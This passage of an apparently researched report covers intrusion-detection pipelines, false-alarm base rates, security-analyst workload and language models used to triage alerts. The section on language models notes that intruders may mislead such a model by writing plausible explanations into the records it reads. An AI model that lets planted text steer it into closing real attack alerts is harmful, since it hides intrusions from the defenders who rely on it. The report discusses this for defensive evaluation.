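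Fernández Maimó and colleagues calculate that an ordinary processor can keep up with about 843,000 flows per second and a graphics card with about 4.3 million. Above that rate, the collector computes a vector only after every second flow, then only after every fourth, which raises the limit to about 17 million. Starting a new virtual machine takes time, so the system extrapolates from the current growth in traffic and requests the machine in advance.

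The detector gave up some response time for higher throughput. To run efficiently, it collects vectors into batches of 16,384 on the processor and 262,144 on the card. When the system switches from the processor to the card, the longest delay rises from about 0.04 to 0.37 seconds, because the larger batch takes longer to fill. That delay is short for detecting a botnet that stays active for weeks. The effect on accuracy is less clear, since the published scores are for vectors computed after every flow. The researchers did not test whether the detector performs as well when it computes a vector only after every fourth flow.

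### Relying on attacks that last

For unseen botnets, the fast stage's recall of 0.71 is also the ceiling for the whole pipeline, if each vector counts separately.

An operator mainly wants to find the infected device, though, and a device that stays infected produces many vectors. In the doctoral thesis *Detección de Botnets y Ransomware en Redes de Datos*, Fernández Maimó (2019) argued that low recall is therefore tolerable, since a botnet will be detected sooner or later. If the fast stage missed each vector independently with a probability of 29%, it would miss five in a row only 0.2% of the time. One way to test the argument would be to count detected devices instead of vectors. *Botnet Detectors Comparer*, a scoring program by Garcia, the dataset's lead creator, counts detected IP addresses and gives more credit for early detection. Neither paper on the 5G design reports such a score.

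The misses are unlikely to be independent. Consecutive vectors share most of their traffic, so whatever hides an attack in one will probably hide it in the next. The follow-up's results for the smallest network also differ greatly between captures:

| Test capture | Botnet | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neris | 0.742 | 0.902 |
| 2 | Neris | 0.631 | 0.544 |
| 6 | Menti | 0.724 | 0.937 |
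| 8 | Murlo | 0.410 | 0.756 |
| 9 | Neris | 0.941 | 0.388 |

The Neris malware appears in three of the captures, with recall of 90% in one and 39% in another. In the worst case, a detector with 71% recall would flag every vector from some devices and none from the rest, so waiting longer would not catch any more devices.

The average recall also understates how many vectors the detector missed. It is close to an unweighted mean of the five captures, but capture 9 holds about 72% of their botnet flows, according to counts in *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Corsini, Yang and Apruzzese, 2021). Weighting each capture by its botnet flows gives a recall of only about 50%.

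The LSTM must also handle false symptoms. The same counts and the precision figures imply that about 0.3% of normal flows trigger a symptom. At that rate, each base station in the imagined city would send about 600 false symptoms per second, and all 50 together would send about 30,000. Phone traffic may give a different rate, but Fernández Maimó also warned that low precision would flood the second stage. The thesis therefore reports the six-layer network's results for unseen botnets, with 87% precision and 48% recall. That choice reduces the load on the LSTM but lowers the recall ceiling to 48%.

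### The missing test of the second stage

The 2018 paper gives no accuracy figures for the LSTM. It also does not specify how accurate the fast stage must be for the LSTM to work, describing that question as "out of the scope of this work". Both papers list a test of the whole system on real 5G data as the next step. By the time of the thesis, talks with a telecommunications company about collecting such data had failed, and the second stage was still untested.

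Corsini and colleagues later tested part of the idea on CTU-13 by comparing an LSTM that reads flows in order with a network of the same depth that reads each flow separately. The LSTM had an F1 score of 95.7%, against 91.5% for the other network, so the order of flows seems to carry useful information. But their LSTM received the full sequence of flows in each attack period and had trained on the same botnets it was tested on. The LSTM in the 5G design would receive a sequence with many real events missing and many false ones added.

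More recent studies have evaluated other detectors under conditions closer to real 5G. *SAGE-5GC* (2026), for example, examines attacks against the core network, and *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) combines radio measurements with flow records. No one appears to have published a test of the complete two-level pipeline, so its overall recall and false-alarm rate are still unknown.

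## How much accuracy do measured fast-and-slow systems lose?

Some researchers have tested complete fast-and-slow systems for both speed and accuracy, unlike the designers of the two-level 5G detector. At moderate loads, these systems can lose as little as 0.01 in F1 score, and choosing better features sometimes eliminates the loss. In simulations with far more traffic, the losses are more than 10%. Most of these tests sorted traffic into common classes, such as applications or devices, so they are weak evidence of how well the same designs would find rare attacks.

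### Deciding on the first packet

ServeFlow, which Liu and colleagues built to identify the application behind a flow, runs up to three models in sequence. A decision tree classifies every flow from its first packet. If that prediction is too uncertain, a LightGBM model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, classifies the flow again from the same packet. Flows that remain uncertain go to a second LightGBM model, which waits for the first ten packets.

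None of the three is a neural network. LightGBM, the tree-based model that beat the convolutional network on ten packets, was also faster and more accurate in the two other tasks the researchers tried. Not every model of this type did as well. XGBoost, which also combines many small trees, scored 0.672 on the first packet, compared with 0.887 for the neural network and 0.921 for LightGBM.

With one worker process and 4,000 new flows per second, ServeFlow classified 76.3% of flows in under 16 milliseconds. Its F1 score was 0.964, compared with 0.973 when the ten-packet model classified every flow. This loss of 0.009 widened the gap to a perfect score by a third, from 0.027 to 0.036. With 16 workers, the system could classify about 48,500 new flows per second. That is 11 times the rate of one worker, rather than 16 times, because the workers also have to exchange data.

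Nearly all the time saved came from not having to wait for more packets. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of packets that the slow model used:

| Packets used by the slow model | F1 score | Average latency | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.945 | 133 ms | 11 ms |
| 4 | 0.956 | 189 ms | 11 ms |
| 6 | 0.960 | 323 ms | 11 ms |
| 8 | 0.962 | 359 ms | 11 ms |
| 10 | 0.963 | 372 ms | 11 ms |

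Going from two to six packets adds 0.015 to the F1 score, while going from six to ten adds only 0.003. The median latency hardly changes because about three-quarters of flows never reach the slow model. If those flows take about 11 milliseconds, the remaining quarter must take around 1.5 seconds on average. The longer delay may matter more to an operator who wants to block attacks, since an unfamiliar attack could well be among the flows that the fast models cannot classify confidently.

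Some flows also end before the slow model has enough data. In the application test, 31% of flows had fewer than ten packets. An intruder scanning for open ports often sends only one or two packets to each, so a model that needs ten would be a poor choice for detecting scans.

Uncertainty was a useful but imperfect guide to which of the decision tree's verdicts were wrong. The roughly half of flows that the tree escalated included 82% to 95% of its errors, depending on the task. The other 5% to 18% were among its more confident verdicts, which no later model would check.

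### Choosing features by their measured cost

A detector can be made faster without losing accuracy if its original design was wasteful. *CATO* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches for good combinations of flow features and packet counts. With 67 possible features and up to 50 packets, about 7 × 10²¹ combinations exist. The tool tries 50 of them, using earlier results to choose what to try next. It turns each candidate into a working program and measures its accuracy and speed, including the time taken to capture packets and calculate features.

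The search produces a Pareto front, which is the set of tested designs that no other tested design beats on both speed and accuracy. In a test of recognising 28 types of household and office device, a standard way of choosing features gave an F1 score of 0.970 with ten packets and took 7.9 seconds per flow. The search found a faster and more accurate design, which used a different set of features, needed only three packets, took 0.1 seconds per flow and scored 0.979.

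On the Pareto front itself, faster systems are less accurate. Wan and colleagues tested application recognition on live traffic at a large university, using one processor core. Accepting an F1 score of 0.93 instead of 0.96 let the program handle 37% more traffic without dropping packets. This trade may not be worthwhile, since the researchers also note that throughput rises easily with more cores. An operator with a spare core could handle the extra traffic and keep the higher score.

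When Wan and colleagues replaced the full speed measurement with the model's computing time alone, the search found worse designs. The speed tests of the two-level 5G detector were similarly incomplete because they left out the time needed to prepare its input.

### Neural networks inside a switch

The largest network links carry too much traffic for a server to examine every packet. At one terabit per second and 900 bytes per packet, about 139 million packets arrive every second. *immUNITY* (2026) describes a design that filters traffic in a switch before closer inspection. In its tests, one processor core on a network card, running a decision tree with a flow table and a set of scan-detection rules, handled 3.3 million packets per second, or about 2.4% of that traffic.

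A switch can forward terabits per second because its chip puts every packet through the same short series of simple operations. *Brain-on-Switch* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) runs a small recurrent neural network on such a chip. Like an LSTM, which is one type of recurrent network, it carries information about earlier inputs forward, in this case packet sizes and the time between packets.

The chip can add numbers and look up values in tables, but it cannot multiply or work with fractions. Yan and colleagues therefore trained the network so that its internal layers output only +1 or −1. A layer that receives eight such values has only 2⁸, or 256, possible inputs. The researchers calculated the output for each possible input in advance and stored the results in a table, so the chip looks up the answer instead of computing it. Each additional input value doubles the size of the table, which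 limits how large the network can be.

The network examines eight packets at a time, moving forward one packet at each step, and adds up the probabilities for each class. A packet counts as ambiguous if the average probability of the leading class is below a threshold. If a flow has too many ambiguous packets, the switch escalates it to a server, where a transformer, a much larger neural network, reads the headers and part of the contents of the first five packets. Yan and colleagues set the limits to escalate at most 5% of flows. Accuracy rose on all four of their tasks as the escalated share increased from zero to 5%.

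They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes, at three traffic levels:

| Task | 1,000 new flows per second | 2,000 | 4,000 | Accuracy of the fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of traffic inside a VPN | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.596 |
| Type of botnet activity | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.327 |
| State of a smart device | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.759 |
| File-sharing application | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.925 | 0.684 |

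The scores fall with load because the switch has limited memory for tracking flows. When it has no room for a new flow, it uses a small decision tree that classifies each packet separately. This tree performs badly, especially on botnet activity, where it is right only about a third of the time. If a detector classified 97% of tracked flows correctly but had to use a fallback with one-third accuracy for 15% of all flows, its overall accuracy would be about 87%. An attacker might be able to cause such a drop by opening many connections.

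Yan and colleagues estimate a normal load at 2,000 new flows per second, based on measurements of a web server at Meta. A mobile network may carry far more. In the hypothetical city used for the two-level 5G design, each base station handles 200,000 flows per second.

In laboratory tests with up to 450,000 new flows per second, the scores barely changed. In a simulation with 7.8 million new flows per second and 1.6 terabits of traffic, macro-F1 fell by about 11.6%. The researchers reached the high laboratory rates by shortening the gaps between packets, so each flow finished sooner and probably freed its memory sooner. On a real network, long-lived connections could fill the switch's memory with fewer new flows per second.

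Escalation also delays traffic, because the server holds packets until the transformer has classified them. With fewer than 4,096 flows at once, the longest delay was just under two seconds. That is tolerable for a download, but in a plant whose control loops run in milliseconds, delaying a command that long could itself cause a fault.

### Sampling instead of escalation

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FENIX*, tried to avoid both the tiny model and the long delay by building a switch with a second chip. This chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The FPGA runs a more capable neural network and returns a result within microseconds, but it cannot analyse every packet the switch forwards. In one of their examples, the switch forwards a billion packets per second and the FPGA can analyse 75 million inputs per second, so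 at most 7.5% of packets can trigger an analysis.

A rate limiter in the switch chooses these packets partly at random. The odds depend on how long ago the flow was last analyzed and how many packets it has sent since, and the limiter holds back very fast flows so that slower ones are also analyzed. Each analysis covers the sizes and timing of the flow's last nine packets. Until the first result arrives, a decision tree in the switch classifies each packet.

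This approach could catch new attacks that escalation on suspicion or uncertainty would miss, because the tree's output doesn't affect which flows the neural network examines. If the tree confidently misclassifies a flow, the neural network can correct the mistake when it examines that flow. An attack that lasts only a few packets may end before then.

Gao and colleagues compared FENIX with FlowLens, an older and much slower design that collects statistics in the switch but classifies them on an ordinary processor, which takes over a millisecond. On a task with 12 classes of malware and ordinary applications, the best version of FENIX that classifies whole flows had a macro-F1 of 0.901, about one point below FlowLens's 0.914. On VPN traffic, FENIX scored higher, with 0.912 against 0.870.

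Accuracy was lower for some individual classes. On the malware task, the same version of FENIX recognised only 73% of traffic from Neris, the botnet that also caused trouble for the 5G detector, and only 50% of traffic from SMB, a common office file-sharing protocol. The published results do not show which labels the other half of the SMB traffic received. If many were malware labels, the detector would raise frequent false alarms in an office that uses SMB.

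One headline figure also appears to be wrong. Gao and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.907 on the malware task for the version of FENIX that classifies single packets with a convolutional network. Calculating F1 for each class from their reported precision and recall, then averaging, gives 0.82. The same calculation reproduces the published scores for the other three versions. At 0.82, this version would rank below N3IC, a competing design that scored 0.858 in the same comparison.

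Like Brain-on-Switch, FENIX kept its accuracy in laboratory stress tests but lost some in simulation, where its macro-F1 fell by about 13.2% at the largest scale. The two systems' scores are not directly comparable. Brain-on-Switch scored 0.863 on VPN traffic when Gao and colleagues tested it, but its designers had reported about 0.925. The later test divided the traffic into seven classes instead of six, which may explain some of the difference.

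### A cascade that slowed the detector down

A system can settle most items early and still be slower than one that runs every item through every stage. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes a three-stage intrusion detector whose first stage settled 76.5% of items, almost the same share as ServeFlow classified in under 16 milliseconds. But the detector processed 4,989 items per second, 19% fewer than when every item went through all three stages (6,172), and its accuracy was the same.

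The first stage is expensive because it runs six models on every item and then checks whether they agree. The later stages add calculations that are cheap by comparison, so skipping them saves little. Let $c_1$ be the time for the six models, $c_2$ the time for the later calculations and $h$ the time spent deciding where to send each item. As a rough approximation that treats the later stages as one, the cascade replaces a cost of $c_1 + c_2$ with

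$$c_1 + h + 0.235\,c_2$$

The cascade saves time only if $h$ is smaller than $0.765\,c_2$. In the test, it raised the time per item from 0.16 to 0.20 milliseconds, so deciding where to send an item must have taken at least 0.04 milliseconds, a quarter of the original processing time. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that operators who mainly need throughput may prefer the version without a cascade.

### From common classes to rare attacks

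None of the tasks used to test ServeFlow and CATO involved attacks. The botnet task in Brain-on-Switch includes four kinds of attack but no normal traffic, so it cannot be used to measure a false-positive rate, and any harmless flow would have to receive one of the four attack labels. The malware task in FENIX includes ordinary applications, but macro-F1 weights its 12 classes equally, whereas nearly all traffic on a working network is normal.

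On such a network, false alarms can increase sharply while accuracy falls only slightly. If a faster design raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but the operator gets ten times as many false alarms. To compare two designs fairly, a tester would set both to the same false-positive rate and measure how many attacks each finds as traffic increases.

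Studies of intrusion detection often focus on accuracy and give speed little attention. In *A transformer-BiGRU-based framework with data augmentation and confident learning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) present a two-stage detector that combines machine learning and deep learning, and test it on NSL-KDD, a dataset based on simulated traffic from 1998. Their review of earlier detectors gives accuracies between 66.2% and 93.0% on this dataset, depending on the detector and the test set. The review mentions speed only in general remarks, for example that one detector's complexity made it less suitable for real-time use. Since NSL-KDD consists of finished connection records, a detector can process them at any pace without missing any records.

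Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *XNET*, come closer to measuring how many attacks a system misses because of its fast stage. They placed a filter in front of Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector that relies mainly on signatures. When such a detector receives twice as much traffic as it can process, it drops about half the packets, more or less at random. The filter instead discards traffic unlikely to be malicious. It passes on everything to or from destinations that few local computers have contacted, but only 1% of packets for destinations that are popular both locally and worldwide. For most other destinations, it passes on the first 20 packets of each flow.

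The filter cut traffic by 78% to 84% on a university's internet link that peaked at 87 gigabits per second, without accidentally losing packets. To measure the effect on detection, Papastergiou and colleagues mixed 20 malware recordings with 15 minutes of campus traffic. Suricata raised 2,792 alerts on the full mixture and 2,780 after filtering, so 99.6% of the alerts remained.

The 12 lost alerts were not spread evenly:

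| Type of traffic | Alerts without the filter | Alerts with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely contacted destinations | 2,473 | 2,473 |
| Shared services | 255 | 253 |
| Name lookups (DNS) | 54 | 54 |
| Popular destinations | 10 | 0 |

The filter removed all ten alerts about traffic with popular destinations. That is too few for a reliable estimate, but malware that communicates through a popular website might escape notice entirely. No infection did so because of the filter in this test, since each recording that lost alerts still triggered others. Papastergiou and colleagues measured recall against Suricata's own alerts, which leaves out any attack that Suricata would have missed anyway. The campus traffic triggered no alerts, but 15 minutes is too short to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

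*SweepSketch* (2026) reports detection, false alarms and load together, but only for carpet bombing, an attack that floods many addresses in a network at once so that no single address receives a suspicious amount of traffic. The detector compares counts of packets and destinations with recent averages and does not appear to use a neural network. The tests measure how the F1 score changes as the number of active address blocks grows, and how recall changes with the deadline for raising the alarm.

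Its false-alarm test used about eight hours of harmless traffic. The detector's basic rules fired 1,164 times, but further checks and a waiting period after each alarm reduced these to 44 alarms in ten episodes, or 1.24 episodes per hour (about 30 per day). All ten involved the same block of addresses, where legitimate bursts of traffic looked like a flood, so the rate on another network would depend on how many blocks behave this way.

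## How many false alarms follow from a small error rate, and who handles them?

An operator can plan for a daily number of false alarms, such as SweepSketch's 30. Most studies instead report a false-positive rate. Even a rate of 0.1% can be too high for an operator, depending on how rare attacks are and how many items the detector examines.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a detector examines $N$ items, and a share $b$ of them (the base rate) belongs to attacks. With recall $r$, it raises $Nbr$ correct alarms. With false-positive rate $f$, it raises $N(1-b)f$ false ones. Precision is therefore

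$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. $N$ cancels out, so precision doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. When attacks are rare, $1-b$ is almost 1, so most alarms are real only if $f$ is smaller than $br$.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through an example that later studies still cite. A small network with a few dozen users writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is only

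$$\frac{0.00002}{0.00002 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.67$$

A third of the alarms are false. The same formula gives the precision for other error rates:

| False-positive rate | Precision with 100% recall | Precision with 70% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Missing 30% of attacks lowers precision only a little, but a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate makes most alarms false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. In results published at the time, anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this example.

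Many networks have fewer than the two intrusions a day assumed here. If the same network had one intrusion a month, precision in the best case would fall from 67% to about 3%.

### From a rate to alarms per day

The number of false alarms per day is roughly the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of decisions per day. A detector that checks a pump every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms. ServeFlow could classify 48,500 flows per second with 16 workers, or about 4.2 billion a day. An attack detector with that speed and the same 0.1% rate would raise about 4.2 million false alarms a day.

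| Decisions | Decisions per day | False alarms per day at 0.1% | Rate needed for ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 1 in 288 |
| One per second | 86,400 | 86 | 1 in 8,640 |
| 1,000 per second | 86 million | 86,400 | 1 in 8.6 million |
| 48,500 per second | 4.2 billion | 4.2 million | 1 in 419 million |

Small tests cannot show that a detector reaches the lowest of these rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent normal items, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A detector with a perfect result on a million normal flows could therefore still raise 3 false alarms per million, or over 12,000 a day at 48,500 flows per second.

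An operator can also begin by setting an alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms the staff can investigate each day. The tester then sets the detector's threshold to keep false alarms within that budget and measures how many attacks the detector finds. The operator should set the budget before the test, because after seeing the results they may be tempted to choose a number that makes the detector look good.

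*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared how many attacks detectors found when limited to ten false alarms a day. The tests simulated a cloud company with 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day. Signature rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day; under the limit, they found none. A method that combines weak evidence about linked people, devices and programs found a similar share, 71%, within the limit.

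Those figures come from thresholds chosen using the test data, which no operator has. When Canale instead set the thresholds on three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others, the better methods still averaged about ten false alarms a day, but each exceeded the false-alarm budget in two to four of the seven worlds.

Attacks are harder to detect within a fixed false-alarm budget as a network grows. When Canale increased the number of people and the traffic tenfold, one method's recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to stand out from ten times as much harmless activity. Detection may be harder still on real data. On login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had carried out practice attacks, the methods found that team's activity only once, even with a budget of 100 false alarms a day. These records came from a single source, so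 the methods had little evidence to combine.

### One attack, many alarms

A single cause, whether an attack or something harmless, can set off hundreds of alarms. Security teams therefore group related alarms into an incident, such as all alarms about one computer on one day, and investigate them together. A detector's error rate per item can be very different from its error rate per incident.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed security alarms, usually called alerts, at a supercomputing facility in Illinois. The alerts came from its security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems and investigates alerts. Between December 2020 and July 2022, three successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts. One attack, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to probe other computers, caused 1,101 of them. A detector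 that caught only this attack would have a recall of 99% when measured by alert but 33% when measured by attack.

Grouping alarms can also turn a low false-positive rate into a high one. Suppose 1,000 computers each produce 10,000 normal flows a day, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. Each computer then has about ten false alarms a day, and almost every computer has at least one. Grouping by computer reduces the 10,000 alarms to about 1,000 incidents, but the false-positive rate per computer per day is almost 100%. If all the false alarms instead came from a nightly backup on ten computers, grouping would leave only ten incidents, and the rate would be 1%. Converting the rate per flow into a rate per computer therefore requires knowing how the false alarms are spread across computers.

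*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of security centres' rules, found that rules without a limit on repeated alerts caused significantly more work for analysts. But merging alerts can discard information. In Illinois, the monitoring software combined the alerts from each network scan into one and left out the list of scanned computers, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of 14.4 million alerts. To find more targets, they had to search connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

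Combining alerts can also separate real attacks from noise. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 known attacks with two false positives. The true recall may be lower because the 592 exclude any attacks that nobody noticed, but the precision is far better than analysts usually report.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

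*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security staff and interviews with 21 from seven centres. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and other answers varied widely. One survey respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another had found 50 real threats in 200 alerts. Still, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

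Most of these "false positives" were what analysts called benign triggers, where the tool correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened. For example, Snort raises many alerts about outdated versions of Java that companies knowingly keep. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale caused an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to slip into websites.

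A better model would not necessarily remove benign triggers. Recognising an unusual event as harmless requires knowing what the organisation is doing, and that information often doesn't reach the people who need it. One analyst described a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told the analysts about. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so this evidence is mostly about rule-based tools.

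Yang and colleagues counted the causes of 14.4 million alerts at the Illinois centre:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts from outside security testers the centre had hired, and 2.6 million about failures in its own logging. At least 27% of the centre's alerts were real if failed attempts count as attacks, but only about one in 13,000 if the attack has to succeed.

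Despite all these alerts, the centre received no relevant network alert for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In all four, the intruder used a compromised account, and the centre learned of the attack from users or other sources. The network is unusually open because researchers around the world log in to it, so a legitimate login from abroad is hard to tell from a stolen one. A company with a stricter firewall might see a different mix of alerts.

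### How people cope with false alarms

When most alarms are false, people may ignore the real ones. Before the 2013 data breach at the American retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

Axelsson suspected that operators would lose faith in a detector once half of its alarms were false, but had to rely on studies of industrial plants because no one had tested this with security alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested 51 people, mostly students, who each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. Both groups recognised about 85% of the real alarms. But of the alarms participants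 passed on for investigation, a median of 80% were real in the first group and only 33% in the second. The second group also took 40% longer.

Much of the fall in precision follows from the base rate. The first group wrongly passed on about 21% of its false alarms. At the same error rate, the second group would have passed on nine false alarms and six real ones, a precision of about 40%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly, so the experiment is better evidence that false alarms take up time than that they harm judgement. It lasted less than an hour, so it could not measure the effect of months of such work.

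The second group took about 21 seconds per alarm. The Illinois centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At that rate, checking even 24,000 would take about 140 hours, which is the work of 18 people on eight-hour shifts without a break. The centre has nine staff, and since 2020 a router has handled some alerts automatically by blocking the addresses involved.

Experienced staff also misjudge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Decisions would probably be even harder to justify if the alarms came from a learned detector without reasons attached.

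### Alarm limits in control rooms

Industrial plants have explicit limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the targets in ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. Each operator console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. An average of more than two in ten minutes is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time.

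One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and two every ten minutes is 288. According to Emerson, a supplier of control systems, these targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. The IChemE Safety Centre says the targets suit large plants with a central control room, and that smaller plants and other industries may need to adjust them.

The limits cover all alarms at a console, not only those from a learned detector. A detector that decides every 30 seconds with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would use 2% of the 144 alarms allowed a day. Fifty such detectors on different machines would reach the limit with false alarms alone. The guidance also defines an alarm as something that requires the operator to act. A message that reports an unusual reading without indicating what to do may belong with a maintenance engineer or the security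 team instead.

Many control rooms already exceed the limits. ABB's *Tens, hundreds or thousands?* reports that an operator in power generation typically receives 2,000 alarms a day, or about 14 every ten minutes. ABB supplies control systems, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious.

An accident in Australia shows the danger at much lower alarm rates. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. A briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, reports that the plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. During one incident, they received 8,500 alarms. The usual daily rate was only slightly above the rate classed as poor in the guidance.

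### Language models as a further slow stage

A language model can read an alert, look up related records, and either close the alert or, if it looks suspicious, pass it to a person. This adds another slow stage to the pipeline. Recall falls by the share of real attacks whose alerts the model closes, and usually no one looks at a closed alert again.

Some tests suggest that language models can tell real alerts from false ones with few errors. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98% of the alerts in one dataset correctly, including all 50 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96% correctly, recognising every real alert but mistaking four false ones for attacks. But 50 false alerts are too few to estimate the workload in practice. A model that judges all 50 correctly could still have an error rate of up to 6%, which at 24,000 alerts a day would mean more than 1,400 false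 escalations.

That test also gave the models a recording of the relevant network traffic. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, made the model search for the evidence itself. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of which were related to the attack. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, each of the five dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

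The model often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30% when at least one did. Asking the model to review its own verdicts did not help. One such review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of the model. One investigated and proposed a verdict, another challenged it, and a third decided. Closing an alert required stronger evidence than passing it on. This system dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 18.4% of all alerts, most of them real. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The system missed four of the other five, which are too few to show reliably how well it handles less common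 attacks.

The system wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At 24,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless or failed attempts, the same rate would produce about 280 false escalations a day at a cost of about $2,600. If only two of the 24,000 alerts came from a successful attack, as on average in Illinois, less than 1% of escalations would lead to a successful attack. But a team of nine could read 280 alerts a day, while it could not read 24,000.

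Canale measured what happens to whole attacks when a language model sorts the alerts from an earlier stage. Over a simulated day and a half, the earlier stage had detected 39 of 73 attacks:

| Final stage | False alarms per day | Attacks reaching an analyst | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 39 of 73 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 of 73 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 of 73 | 12 |

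Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The smaller model took 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 took 6.1. Sorting 169 alerts cost about 20 cents with the smaller model and 2 dollars with Gemini 4, so neither money nor delay was the main obstacle.

Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. In this version, the riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. An improved earlier stage also gives it cleaner alerts. In three simulations, this pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the detected attacks. It did close 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those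 attacks had another alert that reached an analyst.

In three further simulations, the model missed four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. The whole pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks. Intruders may also be able to mislead the model by writing plausible explanations into the records it reads.

The argument for using language models to review alerts is that overworked people leave many unread and misjudge some of the rest. However, a model's misses are hard to see. When attacks are rare, a model can miss them and still have high accuracy, and checking a random sample of closed alerts would reveal little. If one of 24,000 closed alerts belonged to a successful attack, a sample of 100 would have a 0.4% chance of including it. Running simulated attacks regularly, as Canale suggests doing every night, and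 counting how many reach a person would be more informative.

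## What does a high score on NSL-KDD show?

A high score on NSL-KDD can show that one classifier sorts the dataset's records better than another, but it is weak evidence of how well either would work on a real network. Many papers report scores on public datasets, and NSL-KDD is one of the most widely used. Researchers released it in 2009, but its records describe simulated traffic from 1998. To plan for false alarms and missed attacks, an operator needs error rates from traffic like their own.

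### From a simulated air base to 41 features

In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Recordings of real traffic would have exposed private data, so the laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base and ran scripted attacks against it. This produced seven weeks of training traffic and two weeks of test traffic.

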